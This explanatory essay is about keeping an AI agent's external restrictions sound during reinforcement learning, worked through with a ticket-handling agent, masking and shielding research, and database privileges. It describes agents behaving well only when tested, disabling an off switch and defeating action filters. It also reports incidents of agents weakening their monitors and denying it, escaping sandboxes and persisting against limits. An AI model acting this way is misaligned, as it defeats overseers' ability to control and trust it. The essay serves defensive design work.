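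If the developer restores the weights but leaves the reward and data unchanged, the next updates could recreate the problem. The developer also has to remove the data the faulty checkpoint collected, correct the reward and restore the agent's memory from before the change. This requires records of which checkpoint produced which action. Reflection keeps such records for individual tokens in its training system, where one long attempt can span several versions of the model. Rolling back the model does not restore customer records the agent has already deleted.

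Like weekly retraining, online learning doesn't change the database's privileges, whatever the agent's memory contains. Any tools the agent writes to delete customer records will also fail, as long as they run with the restricted login. Updates can still change how often the agent proposes a deletion and what it tries after a deletion fails.

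## Using masks and shields during training, and what the agent learns from them

Restricting the agent's login during training also changes what the agent experiences. Every deletion fails, so deleting never closes a ticket. Whether this makes the agent less inclined to delete depends on when the restriction acts and which action the training program credits with the reward. Most research on this uses games and simulated machines, where the forbidden actions are easy to list.

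### Blocking before the choice or after it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two positions for a *shield*, an external component that permits only safe actions. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks one of them. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent pick from all the actions, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The usual preemptive shield in reinforcement learning is an *action mask*, which sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the policy draws an action.

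Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Within these rules, the agent tries to save heating energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

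The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate would fill the tank from 94 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain during the three seconds that a closed valve must stay closed.

A program finds these limits by treating control of the tank as a game against an environment that can make any move the physics allows. It combines the rules with a rough model of the tank to build a game with 602 states, then works out the states from which the controller can always avoid a violation. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead out of those states. The computation took less than a second and did not involve the agent's weights, so training the agent cannot invalidate the result. However, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning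 in partial observability* (2025) notes that a shielded agent may break the rule if the model does not match the real environment.

The ticket agent's restricted login blocks a proposed deletion without substituting another action, and the agent then chooses again, so the login doesn't exactly fit either position. Hiding the delete tool from the model would be closer to a preemptive shield, and a gate that turns each deletion into a request for approval would be a post-posed one. A true mask is hard to build for an agent that can write any command, because there is no finite list of actions from which to remove deletion.

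### What a mask does to the gradient

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a small example. A policy has four actions with equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%, and every action earns a reward of 1. The policy draws the first action. The table shows the gradient for each action's score, with no mask and with the third action masked.

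| Action | No mask | Third action masked |
|---|---|---|
| First (drawn) | +0.75 | +0.67 |
| Second | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Third | −0.25 | 0 |
| Fourth | −0.25 | −0.33 |

The mask replaces the third action's score with a large negative constant, such as −100 million, before the softmax step. Changing the original score then has no effect on the outcome, so the gradient for that score is zero. The agent learns which permitted action is best but doesn't learn to avoid the forbidden one.

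Masking also keeps training from directly eroding a restriction the agent has already learned, because a masked deletion never earns task reward. Training on other actions can still weaken the restriction indirectly by changing weights it also depends on.

A forbidden action can become less probable even if its score doesn't change. Suppose the ticket agent can delete, ask or ignore the ticket, and all three actions start with a score of 0. With deletion masked, training raises the score for asking to 3 and lowers the score for ignoring to −3. If the developer then removes the mask, the probability of deletion is 4.7%, down from 33% before training, only because the score for asking rose. Deletion is now 20 times as likely as ignoring the ticket, because training lowered the score for ignoring but not for deletion.

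Huang and Ontañón also tested a faulty version they call naive masking, which draws actions with the mask but computes the gradient without it. In the four-action example, this would lower the third action's score by 0.25 times the learning rate. That change depends on the reward for whichever permitted action the agent took, not on the third action being forbidden, so a negative reward would raise the forbidden action's score instead. If the training program first subtracts the average reward, as GRPO does, these changes cancel out on average. Naive masking earned good returns in their experiments, but the policy changed much more at each update. On the largest map, the agent needed 49% of the training run to reach the target score, compared with 18% for correct masking. The same mistake could occur in language-model training if one program generated attempts with a mask and another recomputed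 their probabilities without it.

### What happens when the mask is removed

The experiments used a simplified real-time strategy game in which the agent earned points by harvesting resources. Most possible commands were invalid, such as those that selected a square with no unit on it. Agents trained with a mask scored 40 on all four map sizes. Agents that instead lost reward for invalid commands matched that score only on the smallest map, and only with the mildest penalty. On the larger maps they never averaged more than 1 point. The researchers then ran the mask-trained agents without the mask, in games of at most 200 steps.

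| Map | Score with the mask | Score without the mask | Invalid unit selections per game without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the two largest maps, the agents trained with masking spent at least three-quarters of the maximum number of steps on invalid selections. They still earned far more than the agents trained with penalties, which Huang and Ontañón count in favour of masking. The comparison looks less favourable for safety, because most of the penalised agents had learned to avoid invalid commands almost completely, while the masked ones had not.

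An invalid command in this game does no harm and earns no points, whereas a deletion would work as soon as the login allowed it and would close the ticket. The experiment therefore shows that masked training leaves an agent with no aversion to the masked actions, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would choose a forbidden action that earns reward.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the failure. Because the mask already marks which actions are valid, nothing in training pushes the network to distinguish situations where an action is valid from those where it isn't. In the paper's masked agents, the internal representations of the two kinds of situation had a correlation of about 0.8. Adding an output trained to predict which actions were valid reduced the correlation to about 0.4.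 An agent that used these predictions as its mask scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 with the true mask.

This helps when the true mask is unavailable after training. But the predictions come from the model's own weights, so an agent that relies on them has only a learned restriction.

Zabounidis and colleagues also found a drawback to letting the agent learn from invalid attempts. In one of their examples, an agent must walk down a corridor and descend a staircase at the end. "Descend" does nothing useful in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there, and because the weights are shared, its probability at the staircase also falls before the agent reaches it. They prove that under certain conditions this probability falls exponentially as these updates accumulate. Penalties for deleting customer records could similarly make the ticket agent reluctant to clear temporary files or carry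 out an approved deletion. A mask avoids this because it never lowers the action's score.

### Who gets the credit for a replaced action

Unlike a mask, a post-posed shield can execute a different action from the one the agent proposed, so the training program has to decide which action the reward belongs to. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options, which are to punish the unsafe proposal or to give it the reward that the safe replacement earned.

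Suppose the ticket agent deletes with probability 20%, asks with probability 50% and ignores the ticket with probability 30%. It proposes a deletion, and a gate sends a request for approval instead. A simulated approver answers, the ticket closes and the reward is 1. The plain policy gradient raises the score of the action credited with the reward by the learning rate times the reward times one minus that action's probability, and lowers every other action's score by the learning rate times the reward times that other action's own probability. The table below shows the effects of one update with a learning rate of 0.1. For comparison, the last row shows a masked run in which the agent itself chose to ask.

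| What the training program records | Change in deletion's score | Probability of deletion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed deletion, with a reward of 1 | +0.08 | 22.0% |
| The executed request, with a reward of 1 | −0.02 | 19.4% |
| The proposed deletion, with a penalty of 1 | −0.08 | 18.1% |
| Asking, with deletion masked and a reward of 1 | 0 | 19.8% |

In the first row, training reinforces deletion for a result that asking produced. Deleting and asking now always earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour asking. While the agent still ignores some tickets, the plain gradient favours whichever of the two rewarded actions is already more common. An agent that starts out proposing deletion more often than asking would therefore propose it more and more often. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that unsafe proposals can become part of the best policy under this rule, but they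 regard this as harmless because the shield always replaces those proposals.

In the second row, the agent learns by imitation. It learns from the gate's choice as if it were an example response, and deletion becomes less likely only because asking becomes more likely. The penalty in the third row lowers deletion's score directly, and the agent can learn from it without ever deleting anything. But Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, and they conclude that under either of their two rules, the shield has to stay on after training.

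Penalties may also make the agent worse at its task. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to visit two regions in order while avoiding a moving opponent. Some versions of the agent submitted three actions in order of preference, and the shield executed the first safe one. Only the version that submitted three actions and received no penalties found the best route. The experiment used a single small environment, so it is weak evidence that penalties generally hurt performance.

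### Testing shielded agents without their shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, measured what shielded agents had learned by regularly removing the shield. They used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash. While the agent's snake moved along a corridor, the shield calculated the risk of a collision for each possible turn at the next crossing and blocked those that were too risky.

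The agents learned by *Q-learning*, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. They usually took the action with the highest estimate. Training lasted 270,000 steps. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers ran 1,000 games with the current policy and no shield.

Agents trained with an ordinary shield failed to learn the safety rules. The shield blocked every dangerous turn, so those turns never led to the bad results that would have lowered the agents' estimates of them.

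The researchers also built an *informed* shield, which does give feedback. Whenever the agent reached a crossing where the shield blocked some turns, the training program recorded a reward of −100, the same as for losing a game, for each blocked turn, including those the agent did not try. A strict version blocked turns with a collision risk above 1%, and a permissive one blocked those above 50%.

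For an agent rewarded mainly for eating apples, training with the strict informed shield clearly reduced collisions in games played without a shield, but training with the permissive one did not. The agent trained without any shield still collided least. Training without a shield had an even larger advantage for a second agent, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. Könighofer and colleagues show collisions only as curves, but they report the second agent's wins at the end of training.

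| Shield during training | Wins in 1,000 games without a shield | Wins in 1,000 games with a shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict, informed | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Permissive, informed | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the agent never lost through a collision, so the last column roughly measures how much each agent depended on the shield. By this measure, the penalties from the strict informed shield removed about 40% of the extra dependence that training with an ordinary shield had created. The researchers suggest that penalties worked less well than real collisions because the agent received them for moves that might lead to a collision later, which makes the rule harder to learn. The shielded agents also had less practice getting out of dangerous positions, which may have contributed.

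This doesn't mean the ticket agent should train without its restriction. In Snake, the agent loses 100 points when it collides, so even without a shield it has a strong reason to avoid collisions. The ticket agent's task reward instead favours deletion. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* describes the same kind of mismatch in a car whose reward depends on arriving with enough fuel, while its safety rule concerns collisions.

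Shields can also help an agent learn its task, which gives developers a practical reason to train with them. In an earlier experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a simpler Snake agent trained with a shield won 96 of 100 games, while one trained without it won 54. Both were tested with the shield on. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes a shield before training and applies it as a mask at every step. An agent trained this way gets no direct signal about the blocked actions unless the developer adds one.

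### Proposed and executed policies

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide a general account of how an agent adapts to interventions. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, assumes that the environment carries out whatever action the policy chooses. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function:

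P(a is executed | policy π, state s)

The policy π describes what the agent proposes, and the new function describes what happens. For a mask, it gives forbidden actions a probability of zero and rescales the rest. It can also depend on the whole policy, for instance when a supervisor tests the agent in a simulation before letting it act. What the agent learns in this setting depends on the objective that its training algorithm pursues:

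- *Reward maximisation* looks for the policy with the highest reward actually received, after any interventions. Evolution strategies, which try out variants of a policy and build on the ones that score best, work this way.
- *Bellman optimality* is the objective of Q-learning. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next.
- *Policy value* is similar but uses the next action that the policy takes instead of the best one. An algorithm called Sarsa pursues this objective. Langlois and Everitt test a "virtual" version that uses the next proposed action and an "empirical" version that uses the next executed one.

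Q-learning ignores interventions because of the way it computes value:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here a is the executed action, r is its reward, s′ is the next state and γ (gamma) discounts future rewards. The maximum covers every possible next action, as though the agent could carry out any of them, and the equation omits the function that describes the interventions. The agent learns what each executed action leads to, but not that a supervisor will overrule some of its proposals, so it learns the policy that would be best without supervision.

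Orseau and Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that Q-learning ignores interruptions that temporarily replace its policy, while ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt extend the result to any modification of actions and show that virtual Sarsa also ignores such modifications.

The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A database that rejects every deletion breaks this condition. Q-learning would then never update its value for a successful deletion. That value would stay at its initial estimate or depend on how the network generalizes from similar actions. The result therefore covers interventions that sometimes let the action through, but not permanent blocks.

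### Agents that behave well when tested

In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while the exploit earns 1 and 3. If the agent goes to reality, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would use the exploit in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. 10% of the time, the environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose.

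The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same result every time. The average rewards in the table are calculated from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
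| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always worked honestly in reality would average a reward of 1.8. Q-learning does worse because it keeps trying an exploit that the supervisor keeps stopping. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later interventions, so it stays in the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies find the policy that deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

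In a second environment, the agent has to reach a goal, but a supervisor may use an off switch to stop it on the way. The agent can prevent this by first taking a detour to press a button that disables the switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did.

The same indifference can be harmful. In a third environment, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but random moves then replaced 90% of its choices. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they also ignored this change to their actions. The two algorithms that disabled the off switch did not drink it.

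These results illustrate two ways an agent can get around an intervention. It can change its surroundings so that the intervention no longer happens, as with the off switch, or it can choose actions that do not trigger it, as the evolved policy did by working honestly in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt also cite Saunders and colleagues (2018), in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

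### Where language-model training falls

Langlois and Everitt leave open how the policy-gradient methods used to train language models would behave. They tested a basic one, REINFORCE, in an additional environment where the supervisor preferred to execute the actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four algorithms and ended with the lowest expected reward. They left the explanation to future work.

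For an ordinary gate, the answer can be inferred from the update rule. Let r(a) be the average reward that follows when the agent proposes action a, including the effects of whatever the gate does with it. The expected reward in one situation is then the sum of π(a) r(a) over all actions, and its gradient is

sum over a of π(a) r(a) × gradient of ln π(a)

A language-model training program estimates this quantity by sampling. It takes the text the model wrote, which is the proposal, and weights the gradient of its log-probability by the reward for what actually happened. r(a) already includes the gate's behaviour, so training moves the policy towards higher reward with the gate in place. Policy-gradient training therefore adapts to interventions, as reward maximisation and evolution strategies do, and Q-learning's indifference to them is no reason to expect the same of a language-model agent.

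The argument requires that the gate's decision depend only on the proposal and the situation, as it does with a database privilege. In the REINFORCE experiment and the one with the simulated check, the decision also depends on how the policy would act more generally. The true gradient then includes an extra term for how a change in the policy changes what the supervisor allows. A standard training program omits this term unless it also trains on the attempts made during the check and credits them with reward earned later. Developers who use such checks have a reason to keep those attempts out of the training data, because doing so removes the direct incentive to behave well only when tested. Training on other tasks could still produce that habit through shared weights.

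Language-model training also makes it hard to credit individual actions within an attempt. Suppose the agent tries to delete a record, gets an error message, asks for approval and closes the ticket. With GRPO and a reward for the whole attempt, every token the model wrote gets the same advantage, including those of the failed deletion. If the attempt scored above its group's average, the update reinforces the attempted deletion as well as the request for approval. Over many attempts, this effect averages out if trying to delete first makes no difference to success. Training discourages the deletion only if the failed command lowers the expected reward, for example by wasting time. Li and Shi's method avoids this problem by penalising only the tokens of the offending command.

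### Ignoring or penalising blocked attempts

A developer who trains the ticket agent behind a restricted login has to decide whether a refused deletion should affect the reward. If it doesn't, the agent won't learn to hold back. It may keep proposing deletions as often as before, though nothing gets deleted as long as the login stays restricted. At least training won't directly erode the agent's habit of asking first, since no deletion succeeds and earns reward.

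If refusals lower the reward, the agent learns to avoid them, but it may not learn to avoid the harm. Suppose the agent's login can still update records, and the agent discovers that overwriting every field of a duplicate account also lets the customer log in. The simulated approver answers half of the requests in time, and each refusal lowers the reward by 1.

| Action | Task reward | Penalty for a refusal | Total |
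|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Ask for approval | 0.5 on average | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overwrite every field | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Overwriting gets the highest reward with or without the penalty, and increasing the penalty would not change this, because the database never blocks an update. The penalty only makes the agent stop attempting deletions sooner. To discourage the harm, the developer has to penalise the loss of the record, for example by comparing the database before and after each attempt. The developer can also penalise attempts to delete.

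The developer can also leave refusals out of the reward and teach restraint separately, with example tickets in which the agent asks for approval before deleting anything. The developer can then use Könighofer and colleagues' procedure to check the result. At regular intervals during training, the developer gives the current checkpoint a disposable copy of the database in which deletion works, and counts how many records it deletes without approval. These attempts should not feed back into training, because any successful deletion would earn the task reward.

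## Keeping an external limit sound as the agent improves

An external restriction can become less effective as training continues, even if it stays as the administrator set it. When an agent is refused a deletion, tries again and closes the ticket, task reward reinforces its persistence. A more capable agent is also better at finding actions that the restriction doesn't cover.

Suppose the administrator overlooked one gap, and each approach the agent tries has a probability g of finding it. After n independent approaches, the chance that the agent has found the gap is 1 − (1 − g)^n. If g is 1 in 1,000, an agent that gives up after three approaches finds it 0.3% of the time, while one that tries 500 finds it 39% of the time. If training also raises g to 1 in 100, the agent that tries 500 approaches finds it 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so these numbers are illustrative.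 But if there is no gap, g is zero and persistence makes no difference.

This is why a restriction's clean record with last month's checkpoint is weak evidence that it will hold against next month's. But an administrator who finds a gap in the restriction can close it once for every checkpoint, without retraining.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a change in a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user at the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It restored limited access after writing new tests based on the failures, training the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and adding a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. In replays of earlier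 tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It published no counts, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same actions in the replays.

Newer models don't always push harder against their limits. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Fewer attempts can still lead to more successes. In the formula, halving n while raising g tenfold makes success about five times as likely when the chances are small. The number of flags measures misbehaviour, not how capable each model would be of finding a gap.

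### Conditions that do not depend on the agent

An external restriction has to work even if the agent is trying to get around it. Four conditions make this possible: every route to the forbidden action passes through the restriction, the agent cannot edit the restriction, the restriction blocks the action when something breaks, and the agent gets only the permissions the task needs.

These conditions are much older than language models. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) called for a mechanism that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to test thoroughly. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) added that a system should refuse access by default and give each program the fewest rights it needs. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI has adopted a similar standard for its training environments,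 now requiring limits on an agent's access to hold even against sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach them.

### Covering every route

Denying an agent the right to delete from the customer table blocks only the most obvious way to erase customer records. The agent could also erase them if it owned the table or could overwrite every field, and PostgreSQL has at least two other ways that an administrator can easily miss.

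A stored function is a small program kept in the database. Its creator can set it to run with its owner's rights instead of those of the login that calls it. By default, PostgreSQL lets every login call a new function, so a cleanup function written for administrators may also work for the agent until someone revokes the default permission to call it.

The other is a cascading deletion. Suppose the agent may delete old import batches, and each customer record refers to the batch it came from. If the designer set the database to remove dependent records automatically, deleting a batch also deletes its customer records, even though the agent's login doesn't have permission to delete from the customer table.

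Other routes bypass the database's privileges. Someone with the right cloud credential can delete the whole database or its backups, and the PocketOS deletion went through the cloud provider. Withholding the right to delete is also of little use if the agent can read an administrator's password in a configuration file. The company therefore needs a list of every credential the agent can read and everything each one can be used to do.

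Connections that look unrelated to the task can also be routes around a limit. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after an incident in July 2026, OpenAI reduced the connections between its training environments and the internet but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. When the company had its own agents look for weaknesses in these services, they found some in almost every one. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

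If a connection has to stay, a second barrier can limit the damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls that should prevent a single compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. For the ticket agent, the company could store backups in a separate account where neither the agent nor the database server can delete them. Two barriers can still fail together if they share a weakness, such as one administrator password.

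### Keeping the restriction out of the agent's reach

PostgreSQL stores privileges in its own system tables, which an ordinary login cannot change. The agent's login must not be a superuser, because superusers bypass the privilege checks, and it must not be able to grant privileges to others.

A coding agent may be able to change its own database privileges indirectly. Many companies keep their database settings in files alongside their code, and an automated process applies each new version with an administrator's credential. If the agent can edit those files without anyone's approval, it can effectively edit its own privileges. The company should store the files where the agent can't write, or require a person to approve each change.

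Monitoring software poses the same problem when agents work on the code that starts it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during routine coding tasks, and that one had then denied it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

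Whether the agent misread an instruction or tends to evade monitoring matters a great deal for training, because the two problems call for different remedies. It matters less for the external restriction, because in either case the agent had enough access to weaken the monitor. A monitor that the underlying platform attaches to every program, outside any code the agent can edit, would withstand both errors and deliberate attempts to weaken it.

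METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, also found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring when each sent a researcher to examine it between 21 July and 11 August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

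### Refusing when something breaks

A restriction *fails closed* if a fault blocks the restricted action, and *fails open* if a fault lets it through. Database privileges usually fail closed. If nobody has granted the right to delete, the database rejects the command, and if the database is down, it can't delete anything.

The approval gate needs more care, because it has more parts that can break. A programmer who wants to keep tickets moving might make the gate approve any request that the approval service doesn't answer within 30 seconds, so that everything is approved when the service is overloaded. The gate should return "deny" after a timeout, a crash, or a request for a tool it doesn't recognise. The credential used for approved deletions should also expire after a few minutes, so that a forgotten approval doesn't leave it usable.

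A system meant to stop an agent after an alert can also fail and leave the agent running. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as expected, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. It took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 720 commands in two hours.

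IANS dates this to 2 September, but OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the end of the pause at 1 October, which fits the later date.

OpenAI's August post set a stricter rule for its most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when uncertain is the right default, but the rule relies on people and on a working way to stop the run. Even if both work, 30 minutes is far too long for an action like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Only a check before execution can prevent a single irreversible command.

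### Granting only what the task needs

The more the agent's login can do, the more damage an overlooked gap can allow. The ticket agent needs only narrow rights for its jobs. PostgreSQL can grant the right to update individual columns, which largely solves the problem of an agent destroying records by overwriting them.

| Job | Right the agent needs | Broader right to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | Read that customer's records | Read every customer's records |
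| Correct a phone number | Update the phone column | Update every column |
| Take a duplicate account out of use | Update the status column | Delete the record |
| Record what it did | Add entries to the log | Change or delete log entries |

PostgreSQL can also restrict a login to certain rows, so that an agent working on one customer's ticket can't access anyone else's records. The ticketing software must then set which customer the session covers. If the agent can change that setting with its own command, the restriction depends on the agent's cooperation again.

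Rights should also end with the task. A credential that lasts for only one task gives the agent less time to use it for something else, and any copy left in a log file soon stops working. OpenAI's August post lists reducing standing privileges (rights that remain in force when no task is using them) among the changes to its research environments.

The same principle explains how OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October with live internet access blocked. Its agents need to learn to browse but don't need the live internet for that, so the company built a stored copy of parts of the web for them to practise on. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company plans to keep the block until its safeguards justify broader access, without saying what improvements that would take.

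### Testing the restriction against capable agents

A script can find many gaps in a database's privileges without a language model. It can log in to a disposable copy of the database with the agent's credential, try each forbidden operation, and report any that succeed. The company should run it after every change to the tables, functions or privileges. The result doesn't depend on the agent's weights, so it remains valid when the company deploys a new checkpoint.

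The script covers only the routes its writer thought of. To look for others, the company can instruct an agent to cause data loss in the copy. This agent should be at least as capable as the one being restricted, and the company should repeat the test when a much stronger checkpoint becomes available. If the test agent finds nothing, that is useful evidence about agents of its own ability but weak evidence about better ones.

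Before it resumed training, OpenAI had test agents search for weaknesses, using hundreds of billions of tokens, TechCentral.ie reports. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses in open-source software and in the company's own services, some of which let them reach the live internet, according to The Tribune. OpenAI says they did not find a route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is the company's own account, and it is narrower than a claim that no route existed. OpenAI also acknowledges that future models may find weaknesses nobody knows about yet. It has set aside computing power for continuous testing and made the results part of its *safety cases*, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

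A research environment is much harder to secure than one database login. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* cites an OpenAI security engineer who explained that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and modify the environments. The ticket company can keep its restriction small enough to check completely, or nearly so, by giving the agent a short list of database operations instead of a general command line.

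### What external restrictions cost

Restrictions can also stop an agent from doing useful work. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduces a system called CaMeL. In CaMeL, one model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted material such as emails. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against fixed rules. An instruction planted in an email therefore can't add a step to the program.

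On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, an agent with CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. The agent with CaMeL solved fewer partly because its first model has to plan before it has read the data. A request such as "do what the email asks" gives that model too little to plan with, and an attacker could also exploit this kind of request.

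CaMeL restricts how data can influence every tool call, so the burden it imposes is a poor guide to the burden of withholding a single right. For the ticket agent, that burden depends on how many tickets really need a deletion. If 4% do, and approvers answer half of these requests in time, the share of tickets closed on time would fall by two percentage points. With 1,000 tickets a week, staff would have 40 requests to review, which would take 80 minutes at two minutes each. Letting the agent mark duplicates as inactive would reduce both the number of late tickets and the review time.

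Enforcing external limits also takes computing power and time from the developer. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though the share varies widely. For two weeks in the summer, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy while it strengthened its environments and monitoring. Complete physical separation would be more disruptive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom UNN cites, said that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the security benefit would justify this for a company acting alone.

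These costs matter for safety as well as for budgets, because they give people a reason to loosen the restriction.

### How people loosen a restriction

When an agent fails on an urgent ticket because it lacks a database privilege, a tired administrator might grant the privilege to get the ticket closed and never revoke it. If this happens once a month and each exception has a 2% chance of opening a route to deletion, there is a 38% chance that at least one has done so after two years. The PocketOS token is an example of what overly broad rights can lead to, although the reports don't say how it got them.

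Confidence in one restriction can also lead people to relax another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, during cybersecurity evaluations run with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard reports that the usual safeguards were absent because OpenAI had expected the models to stay inside the sandbox.

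Human approval can weaken through habit. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. But if an approver accepted 93% of requests regardless of their content, the approval step would stop only 7% of forbidden deletions.

People seem to supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be watching the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance, which is reasonable for code they can restore but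 a poor substitute for approval when a deletion is irreversible.

Fewer permission requests can make each one easier to take seriously. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing its coding agent reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The sandbox limits the agent's access to files and the network, and the agent has to ask only when it needs to go beyond those limits. The ticket company can do the same by requiring approval only for deletions and using narrow database rights to limit everything else.

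The company can also test its approvers by occasionally inserting a fake deletion request that they should refuse. If they refuse all of 20 such requests, the 95% upper bound on how often they would approve a bad one is still about 14%, so the company has to keep testing.

Exceptions to the database privileges are easier to track. An administrator can save a list of the approved privileges, compare it with the current list every day, and remove any privilege that has no recorded reason or has passed its expiry date. The saved list serves the same purpose as the frozen comparison model for a learned restriction, but the comparison is exact because the privileges are a short list that a person can read.

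## What remains when weights are stolen, published or fine-tuned by customers

A saved list of database privileges protects the company's own database, but it doesn't restrict what a copy of the agent's model does elsewhere. The restrictions the developer can still enforce depend on who runs the model and who can change its weights.

With a *hosted model* that nobody else can change, the developer controls both the weights and the system that runs the model, and outsiders can attack the learned restriction only through the text they send. With a *fine-tuning service*, customers influence the weights, but the provider still runs the model. After the weights are stolen or published, the developer controls neither the weights nor the system that runs them. For the ticket agent, the cases compare as follows.

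| Restriction | Hosted model | Fine-tuning service | Stolen or published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
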